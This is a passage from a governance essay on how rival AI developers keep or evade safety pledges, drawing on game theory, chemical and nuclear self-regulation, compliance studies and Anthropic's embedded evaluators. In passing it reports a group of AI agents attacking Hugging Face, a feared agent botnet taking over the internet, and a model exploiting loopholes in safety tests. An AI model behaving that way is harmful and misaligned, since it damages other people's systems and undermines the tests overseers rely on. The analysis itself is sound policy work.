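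Quick discovery also matters in the model. If each firm's new models stay hidden until it deploys them, a cheat can build a lead before its rival responds. If working safely halves a firm's speed, racing unseen for six months gains it a lead worth three months of full-speed work. At intermediate risk, pacing lasts only if cheating is discovered soon enough. With a constant risk and the example's other values, the longest tolerable delay is about seven times as long at a risk of 0.9 as at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten the delay in discovery.

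*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the shared catastrophe cancels out when each side weighs moving now against waiting, so the fear of coming second drives both into a race. This makes sense if developer A's restraint can't make anyone safer. If developer B will build the same dangerous model next week, A faces the same disaster whether or not it waits, so it might as well be first.

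In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the risk depends on how far the leader has got, so the leader can reduce it by slowing down. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how closely the rival follows. A company can give the world some time by waiting if it has a six-month lead, but almost none if its lead is a week, unless its rival waits too.

### Safety promises with a rival clause

A company can guard against complying alone by making its promise conditional on what its rivals do. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has really changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall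 risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic's change was larger. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

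OpenAI's clause frees the company from its duty only if a rival has released a dangerous system with weak safeguards, which outsiders may be able to check. Anthropic's clause requires just that a rival be close behind. Among companies that overtake one another every few months, this will often be true even if every rival is behaving responsibly. Anthropic also judges for itself how big its lead is.

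Amodei's position is somewhat stronger than the policy. In his November essay, he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. But that statement is about building AI at all, so a rival can't learn from it what Anthropic would do about one model with inadequate safeguards.

Good arguments support such clauses. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, withholding another equally capable model prevents little additional harm, and the careful company loses revenue and influence. Amodei believes a company can do more to improve others' practices when it is in the lead, although he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. An unconditional promise may also be hard to believe if keeping it would ruin the company. In the repeated game, cooperation depends on conditional behaviour, because A complies for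 fear that B will stop if A does.

The danger is that the clauses trigger one another. Suppose four developers each require filters that withstand 200 hours of attack, and each may relax this requirement as long as it stays stricter than its laxest rival. A fifth developer then releases an equally capable model whose filters last 50 hours. The other four could all cut their requirement to 60 hours without breaking a promise. The laxest developer would in effect have set the standard for everyone, and the others would have no obligation to return to 200 hours if it later improved.

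OpenAI's condition about overall risk might not prevent this. Each of the four could judge, perhaps correctly, that its own change added little to the existing danger, while the four changes together added a lot.

Mistakes could start the process too. If each of five developers has a 5% chance per quarter of wrongly appearing to have weak safeguards, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 64%. Developers therefore have reason to confirm a breach before responding, as OpenAI says it would. They also have reason to respond in proportion, rather than abandon the agreement permanently as the players in the repeated game do.

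Conditional promises can also fail even if no developer loosens its commitments. If Anthropic will slow down only when OpenAI does, and OpenAI only when Anthropic does, both can keep racing without breaking their promises. To slow down, they need a common starting date or a developer willing to go first.

It seems best to make only part of a promise conditional. A company could keep some safeguards whatever its rivals do, let an outsider decide whether a rival had fallen short, and commit to restoring the stricter rule once the rival complied. That would preserve the threat that deters cheating while limiting how far standards could fall.

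### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing*, published in 2023, applies the condition in the other direction, so that one company's dangerous test result stops several companies. Alaga and Schuett describe five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and stops work on similar models.
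3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models of their own.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The companies would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and hold back research that could help others build them. They couldn't restrict access to models whose weights they had published, so the scheme's members are asked not to publish the weights of frontier models.

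The third step protects a company that reports bad news. A developer with a six-month lead loses half of it by pausing alone for three months, but keeps all of it if its rivals pause too. But those rivals have to stop because of someone else's model, and they have the strongest reason to claim that their own models aren't similar. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as similar and where the danger threshold should be, so the companies could disagree about both during an emergency.

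The scheme comes in four versions:

| Version | Who runs the tests | What keeps developers to it | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all members | The auditor | The auditor |
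| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator, which can impose fines | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start but also the easiest to abandon, and Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the others. A contract is better, but courts in many legal systems would find it hard to force a company to stop, so a developer could pay the penalty and carry on. If the penalty is $200 million and a three-month delay would cost $1 billion, the developer would save $800 million by defecting. The contract would also have to comply with antitrust law.

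Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising. Every member would face the same tests and thresholds, and none would decide alone whether it had passed. But they expect developers to hesitate to give one organisation that much power. Letting each company choose its own auditor would ease that worry, but a company falling behind might then want its auditor to trigger a pause so it could catch up.

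In an expert survey, 93% of 51 respondents agreed that AI laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The principle is popular, but the respondents' agreement committed them to nothing. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra in August 2026 was closer to a real test. OpenAI paused alone, and no agreement required Anthropic or Google to pause too. If the planned Standards Authority tested models itself, it could become a shared auditor, but its founders would first have to promise to stop when it told them to.

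### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei's September essay proposes slowing development rather than halting it. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argues that researchers can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

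His two main reasons for changing his mind were the Hugging Face attack and the acceleration in AI research. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He writes that other companies should act as if the attack had happened to them.

The plan has three steps, which companies and governments don't have to complete strictly in order. In November he added five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI without effective limits), and pacing the frontier. Much of the plan still depends on others:

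| Part of the plan | What Anthropic promises by itself | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | To admit them; it had begun working with them by November | Governments, to require the same of other companies |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | No binding limit of its own in the September plan | Other companies in democratic countries, with government support for some measures |
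| Agreement with authoritarian states | Nothing it could deliver alone | The US and other governments, and a way to verify compliance |
| The five principles for legislation | Some voluntary first steps, which it hopes to formalise over time | Congress |

Anthropic's unconditional promises slow it down relatively little, and the limits that would slow it down most depend on its rivals or on governments. A sceptic could conclude that Anthropic has given up only what was easy to give up. Fudenberg and Koh observe that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported pacing, but this doesn't refute the sceptic, because expressing support was also easy.

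Admitting evaluators first makes sense if the companies are in a stag hunt. Anthropic can do so without risking much, and if its rivals do the same, each can find out whether the others are really slowing down. The offer would also be awkward for a company that intended to cheat, so it is better evidence of good faith than a speech. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, the evaluators would only make defection visible, and the companies would still need a reason to fear being caught.

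By November, Amodei was asking for a law to supply that reason. He still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A law that applied to every American developer would remove much of the risk that a company that slowed down would fall behind its American rivals, but not the risk that a Chinese developer would keep going. Until Congress passes one, a company that slows down has to rely on its rivals' restraint, and none of the six joint arrangements made since 2023 limits how fast they may go.

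## Opportunism behind a shared pledge

A company that would lose by openly breaking a pledge can stay in and quietly do less than it promised. The economist Oliver Williamson called such behaviour opportunism, which he defined as "self-interest seeking with guile". The definition covers a developer that signs a testing agreement, advertises its membership and then skips the tests, but not one that refuses to sign because tests are expensive, since that developer deceives nobody. It also covers disclosing facts selectively so that others draw the wrong conclusion. Williamson didn't think that everybody behaves this way, but it is hard to tell in advance who will, so honest parties have to protect themselves against everyone.

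### Three ways to evade a promise

Adverse selection happens when the companies with the most to hide are the most eager to join. Suppose hospitals start buying AI models only from members of the planned Standards Authority. A developer with poor safeguards would gain more from membership than one that hospitals already trust, so it has more reason to apply.

Moral hazard is a member's temptation to make less effort after joining because outsiders can't see how hard it is trying. For example, a member might cut its outside testing from six weeks to one once it is known as a member. A possible real case is from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to assess new OpenAI models, compared with months previously. OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts could be true, and outsiders couldn't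 tell whether the shorter tests were worse.

A company can also follow the wording of a promise while defeating its purpose. The White House Accord requires an external auditor but sets no minimum for the audit. A signatory could hire a respected firm, give it two days a year on site, and truthfully announce that it had an external auditor.

A label that covers both careful and careless companies rewards all three kinds of evasion. Suppose five developers share such a label. Buyers would pay $100 million for a careful developer's services and $40 million for a careless one's. The buyers learn how many members are careless but not which ones, so they pay every member the average. Being careful costs a developer $30 million.

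| Careless members | Price paid to each member | A careful member keeps | A careless member keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $70 million | – |
| 1 | $88 million | $58 million | $88 million |
| 3 | $64 million | $34 million | $64 million |
| 5 | $40 million | – | $40 million |

A member earns more by being careless whatever the others do, so all five are careless and earn $40 million each, when they could have earned $70 million each by all being careful. If buyers could identify the careless members, a careful member would earn $70 million and a careless one $40 million, so no member would gain by being careless.

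### Responsible Care and its members' pollution

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme offers unusually good evidence on whether companies act opportunistically behind a shared pledge, because American law has required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. The trade association required all its members to adopt the programme. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they specified activities rather than results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

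Members assessed their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the late 1990s the association had never expelled a company for failing to carry out the codes.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

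The study measured pollution by adding up each facility's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. It then estimated how much a facility of the same size and product type would normally release that year. It classed any facility that released more than this as a poor performer, even if its total was small.

Members were dirtier than non-members in 1990. They released more than their size and products would predict, and they operated in dirtier branches of the industry. Over the next six years they improved more slowly, relative to similar facilities, than non-members did.

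King and Lenox also looked at whether firms improved faster once the programme existed. In one of their estimates, the average yearly reduction in emissions rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. They suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

### How far selection explains the results

A simple comparison of members and non-members can mislead, depending on why firms joined. The programme would look worse than it was if firms that were struggling to reduce pollution joined to learn from others, and better than it was if firms that were about to clean up anyway joined to get the credit.

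King and Lenox tried to address this by comparing each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between firms. The members' disadvantage was then no longer statistically significant. But this method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and there weren't many. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to claim that the programme slowed its members down, though they are more confident that it didn't speed them up. They also mention that part of the result could have an innocent explanation, because members would have looked dirtier than they were if they reported their emissions more carefully than other firms.

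Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used more data, covering 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They also used a better method to separate the programme's effect from the reasons for joining, looking for circumstances that made a firm more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant in question.

For example, suppose regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Membership then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Researchers can use many such cases to estimate how membership affects a plant's pollution. The method fails if lessons from New Jersey also help Dow clean up in Louisiana, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger have to assume such effects are negligible.

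The study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of reductions.

An earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee. Without a correction for which firms had joined, membership was associated with about 20% more pollution. With the correction, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5% and could not be distinguished from zero. Selection therefore accounted for most of the apparent harm in that version.

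The raw trend gives the opposite impression. In the same version, average air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among members in the 1990s and by only 2.6% among non-members. The association could have truthfully advertised these figures. But members started out dirtier, and dirty plants often have cheap improvements left to make.

No version of either study found that membership reduced pollution on average. The evidence that membership increased pollution is weaker, because the estimated increase went from roughly zero to 15.9% as the researchers changed their sample and methods. The lack of evidence for a reduction matters more to anyone deciding whether to trust such a programme.

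The studies also don't clearly show guile. Most members already belonged to the trade association before it created Responsible Care, so they can't have joined to hide behind the programme. King and Lenox found that firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were dirtier for their sector than firms that stayed out, but so were the firms that left. It seems more likely that the association had always included many heavy polluters than that polluters joined to protect their reputations. Moral hazard seems the better explanation for what happened afterwards, though a firm could also have fallen behind without intending to deceive anyone.

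### Accidents and outside certification

The programme did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two researchers, applied a similar correction to 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a lower estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implies savings of $180 million a year.

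One explanation for the difference is that companies kept the part of the promise that served them. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its own staff and makes the news. Slow emissions mostly harm the neighbours, who may never find out. If AI developers behave similarly, they will take more care to prevent failures that embarrass them, such as an agent that attacks another company, than to prevent harm that nobody can trace to a particular model.

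Responsible Care had no outside check for about its first 13 years, then made third-party certification mandatory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covers 1,136 facilities over the same years and reports no significant effect on accidents.

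These results count against the view that Responsible Care failed only because nobody checked. They don't show that checking is useless, because a certifier can only apply the standard it is given. If the standard requires a company to have a programme for reducing waste, the certifier can confirm that the programme exists even if the waste stays the same.

### Better results from ISO 14001

The environmental management standard ISO 14001 has a better record. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities classed as major sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. In their other study, certified facilities also complied better with government regulations.

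A facility must pass an outside audit to get the certificate. The title refers to a "weak sword" because little else threatens a facility that shirks. The standard, like Responsible Care, sets no limit on pollution. A certified facility also doesn't have to publish its auditor's findings.

The audits may explain the better results, but so may the way facilities join. A chemical company that wanted the trade association's lobbying had to join Responsible Care to get it. A facility that applies for ISO 14001 wants the certificate itself, and its managers may already be serious about pollution. Other studies of the standard have had mixed results. The evidence seems to show that a voluntary programme with outside audits can work, but not that adding audits to a weak programme will make it effective.

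The Standards Authority could resemble either programme. If companies join mainly to gain influence over policy, as chemical companies did, membership will be weak evidence of how careful they are.

### Compliance with the White House commitments

King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries because outsiders wouldn't have the data. Researchers who study AI developers have no equivalent of the chemical industry's emissions reports, so they have mostly had to measure what companies publish about their own conduct.

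In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Klyman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) turned each of the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on whether public evidence showed that they had done what they promised. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was a little over half.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. This doesn't show that membership makes companies more reliable, because the members are mostly large companies that build frontier models and publish long reports about them, and they would probably have scored well anyway. Apple also signed a year after the first companies, so it had less time to act.

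The companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero. But the scores depend on what companies disclose, and a company has good reason to keep its security private. A company with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed nothing, and one with mediocre security might score well by describing it in detail. A low score therefore means that the public can't tell whether a company kept its promise.

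The rubric can also give developers too much credit. A developer could earn points for publishing a thorough description of its red-teaming even if it gave the red team too little time. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the design of the commitments. The companies made public promises to the White House, but nobody set up a way to monitor them or report the results publicly. More than two years later, much of what the companies had done remained uncertain.

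### Missing frameworks and late reports

The Seoul signatories' promise to publish safety frameworks by the February 2025 summit was easy to check. By March, about 12 of the 20 had published theirs, several in the last days before the summit.

The 12 include xAI, which had released only a draft. The draft covered only future models not yet in development, so it placed no obligations on xAI for the models it was then building or selling. xAI said it would revise the draft within three months but took until August. Anyone counting published frameworks would record xAI as having complied in February, even though a rival couldn't have learned from the draft what would make xAI hold back its next release.

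Developers have also published safety reports late or not at all. Three cases from 2025 are well documented:

| Model | What the developer did | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opened it to the public in March and published a model card about three weeks later | Google called the first version experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Released it in April without a safety report | OpenAI said that it wasn't a frontier model |
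| xAI's Grok 4 | Released it in July and published a model card about six weeks later | An adviser to xAI said that it had tested for dangerous capabilities |

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google replied that it was fulfilling those commitments.

Google's defence depended on the meaning of "release", and OpenAI's on the meaning of "frontier". If an experimental version that anyone can use isn't a release, Google's card was on time. OpenAI's defence is harder to accept under the White House text, which promised reports on significant new models more powerful than those available in 2023. GPT-4.1 wasn't OpenAI's best model by 2025, but it was clearly better than the GPT-4 of 2023 at tasks such as programming. OpenAI had in effect taken "frontier" to mean the best models at the time, while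 the commitment used a fixed 2023 baseline.

Missing and late reports weaken the pledge, because the reports are supposed to let outsiders judge a model when it becomes available, and one that arrives six weeks later can't do that. Nothing suggests that any of the three models did serious damage as a result of its missing or late report. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, made part of this duty law by requiring large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

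### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than any one pledge. It was published in July and was still the latest edition the institute listed in early December. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to June 3. The grading scale runs from 0 points for an F to 4.3 for the top mark.

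| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety frameworks | Signed at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes, through Google |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | Yes, as Zhipu AI |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
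| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Yes |

Signing the Seoul commitments is a weak guide to a developer's score. The seven signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67, but signatories rank both first and last, and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than two of them without signing. The comparison also slightly favours the signatories, because compliance with the Seoul commitments is one of the 37 indicators.

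More than a year after the Seoul deadline, Z.ai still had not published a safety framework, and the reviewers told Mistral to publish a full one. xAI had a framework, but the reviewers found that the company had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision, so its thresholds were in effect not binding. They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. xAI nevertheless signed the White House Accord two months later, with the same standing as Anthropic.

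According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The companies changed their policies in public, where rivals could read them, so the changes aren't guile in Williamson's sense. But the Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds. A company can therefore relax a threshold as its model approaches it, and release the kind of model the commitments were meant to stop without breaking its Seoul promise.

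Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the controls they need. It also objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* includes a similar reply and a complaint from the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that Mistral had ignored many attempts to reach it.

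Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One covers stopping users from training away a model's safeguards, which is hard for any company that publishes its weights. But such a company can still publish a safety framework, as Mistral promised to do at Seoul. Meta released open models for years and wrote one.

The index has other limits. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Each grade is an average of confidential judgements by reviewers, who could weight the indicators as they saw fit. A company that answers surveys and documents its practices will also look better than an equally careful company that doesn't.

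Gray Swan's tracker avoids that last problem because it tests the models themselves. iAfrica reports that open-weight models also performed worst on the tracker, which gives some independent support to the low grades for open developers. Google DeepMind came third in the index in July, but in December its Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes in most of Gray Swan's tests. Neither project can establish whether a company did the testing it promised its rivals.

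### Whether vague wording is opportunism

Many of these disputes are possible only because the pledges use words like "significant" and "appropriate". Wang and colleagues found that the White House commitments were often unclear about what a promise meant and what a company had to do to keep it. A sceptic might conclude that the companies wanted the wording to be vague.

The vague wording also has an innocent explanation. In 2023 nobody knew how to measure most of the dangers, and the text had to suit companies as different as OpenAI, which builds frontier models, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. Vague wording can even produce more safety than a definite rule. Suppose six developers think the right amount of testing is 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 and 8 weeks, and none will promise more than it thinks right. The longest period all six would agree to is two weeks. They would do 12 weeks of testing in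 total if they signed a two-week rule and came to treat it as the norm, but 32 if they promised "adequate" testing and each followed its own view.

Under the vague pledge, however, the developer that tests for two weeks gets the same credit as the two that test for eight. Over time, the careful developers may notice that they get no extra credit for the additional six weeks. Everybody then has a reason to be careless, as with the label in the earlier example.

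The wording of a pledge can't show whether a company is being opportunistic, since honest and dishonest companies would sign the same sentence. How the company later interprets the pledge is more informative. A company is probably sincere if it publishes its interpretation before a launch and keeps to it even when that is against its interests. It looks worse if the company defines a term only after someone asks about a missing safety report. By that standard, OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model looks bad, though one case doesn't establish a pattern.

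Vagueness also becomes harder to excuse as measurement improves. Amazon and Meta have both written cyber thresholds that specify the attacker's skill or the target's defences, so thresholds can be more precise. The reviewers for the July index recommended that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable, and that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. The wording in 2023 seems to have been vague mostly so that 16 companies would sign. By late 2026 the leading developers knew far more about testing, but they still signed an Accord that doesn't define what counts as an adequate audit.

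Each signatory could reduce the problem without reopening the negotiations by publishing its own interpretation of the terms now, including which models count as significant, how soon after release a report is due, and how much time an auditor gets. The interpretations would differ, but rivals would be able to see if a company changed its own in the week of a launch.

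## Monitoring and sanctions without a state

Rivals that catch a company departing from its own interpretation of a pledge still need some way to make it regret doing so. The economist Gary Becker set out how large a penalty has to be in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about profit will keep a rule when:

**gain from breach < chance of detection × penalty**

Suppose a month's delay for testing costs a developer $0.5 billion, and an early release has a 50% chance of coming to light. The penalty must then exceed $1 billion. The harder a breach is to detect, the larger the penalty has to be:

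| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5 billion |
| 25% | $2 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion |
| 90% | $0.56 billion |

Mild penalties were enough for the fishers of Alanya partly because anyone who took another fisher's assigned spot would almost certainly meet that fisher there. AI developers work in private, where violations are harder for others to notice, so they are closer to the top of the table.

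False accusations raise the penalty needed to deter violations. If a careful company has a 10% chance of being punished by mistake, complying lowers its risk of punishment by only 40 percentage points, from 50% to 10%. The penalty must then exceed $0.5 billion / 0.4, or $1.25 billion. False accusations are a concern for AI because test results are often ambiguous.

### Which private penalties are large enough

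Four private penalties might cost a developer $1 billion if it has annual sales of $50 billion and loses 50 cents of profit for every dollar of lost sales.

An expelled company loses the benefits of membership. Unlike a broker expelled from FINRA, a developer expelled from the planned Standards Authority could carry on as before, so membership itself would have to be worth $1 billion for expulsion to be an effective sanction.

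**Publicity** could easily cost a company worth $1 trillion $1 billion on paper, since that is only 0.1% of its value. But investors will sell over a broken promise only if they expect customers to leave or governments to act, and they may even be pleased that the company shipped early. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and Meta from sixth to fourth, but it is unknown whether a lower place costs a company any money.

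**Losing insurance** hurts a company that can't operate without it. American developers generally don't need an insurer's approval to release a model, and a large developer could cover many of its own losses. An extra premium of $50 million would be far too small to deter a breach worth $500 million to the developer.

Lost customers are the most promising penalty. The developer in the example would lose $1 billion if 4% of its sales disappeared for a year. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points to Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but carmakers take part. But car buyers have a personal reason to care about the ratings, because they will be in the car. A bank that buys an AI model cares whether it leaks the bank's data, but has much less reason to care whether it helps somebody attack a hospital.

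The state can also punish a broken voluntary promise if the company lied about it. American law forbids companies from deceiving customers or investors, so a developer that advertised six weeks of outside testing but did only one week could face a lawsuit. This legal risk gives developers a reason to make specific promises if they want rivals to believe them, and vague ones otherwise.

### How the nuclear industry polices itself

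The strongest case of an industry policing itself is probably the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees describes it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could finish nuclear power for all of them. INPO puts pressure on a badly run plant in several ways:

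- **Peer inspections.** A team of about 20 people, some of them on loan from other companies' plants, spends around two weeks watching how the staff work. They know what a well-run control room looks like because they run one themselves.
- **Rankings.** Each plant gets a grade. At a yearly meeting, INPO shows the chief executives how every plant did, so the head of the worst one sits among colleagues who know it.
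- **Insurance.** The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. Federal rules oblige plant operators to carry insurance, which makes expulsion a serious threat.
- **A regulator.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a company or shut its plant.

INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential because it expects staff to speak more freely if their comments won't be made public. It therefore relies on shame among peers rather than publicity.

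Plants did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO was not solely responsible for this improvement, because the NRC also tightened its rules over the same period.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO criticised the plant for years, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, did too little about it. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the company's board, and the company's two top executives left soon afterwards.

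AI developers lack most of these conditions. Electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could inspect a plant in Pennsylvania that didn't compete with his employer. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn trade secrets worth billions. No insurer can stop a developer from operating, and no American agency has the NRC's standing authority over AI models, though the government showed with Fable 5 that it could shut a model down.

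Rankings would be the easiest part to copy. Once a year, the Standards Authority could show the heads of its member companies how their safeguards compare, at almost no cost. I doubt this would do much by itself, because the heads of AI companies are trying to beat each other, whereas utility executives needed each other's goodwill.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Developers won't admit one another's engineers, so the nearest substitute for a peer inspector is an embedded evaluator. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that these evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is imperfect, as Anthropic has admitted. A bank can't choose its supervisor, and the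 supervisor works for an agency that can punish the bank.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

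Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that evaluators have no access to the architecture because they may also work with Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. Anthropic also keeps the team separate from METR colleagues who work with it on other projects.

Most other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

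| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| 3 | Like an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has first-tier access, which it is using to review what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is also an evaluator.

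A separate METR project has already tested how much an outsider can say about a developer. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded that by October the pace was about twice what it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR published this finding in a month when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which made the timing awkward.

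But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

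His argument is reasonable, but a company with something to hide could make the same one. A second evaluator with the same access could help by reading the redacted passages and stating publicly, without revealing their contents, whether they support METR's conclusions.

The project also shows what happens after detection. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If she is right, an outsider working inside the company spotted a crossed threshold, as the evaluators are meant to do. METR had no power to make Anthropic act. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to the policy.

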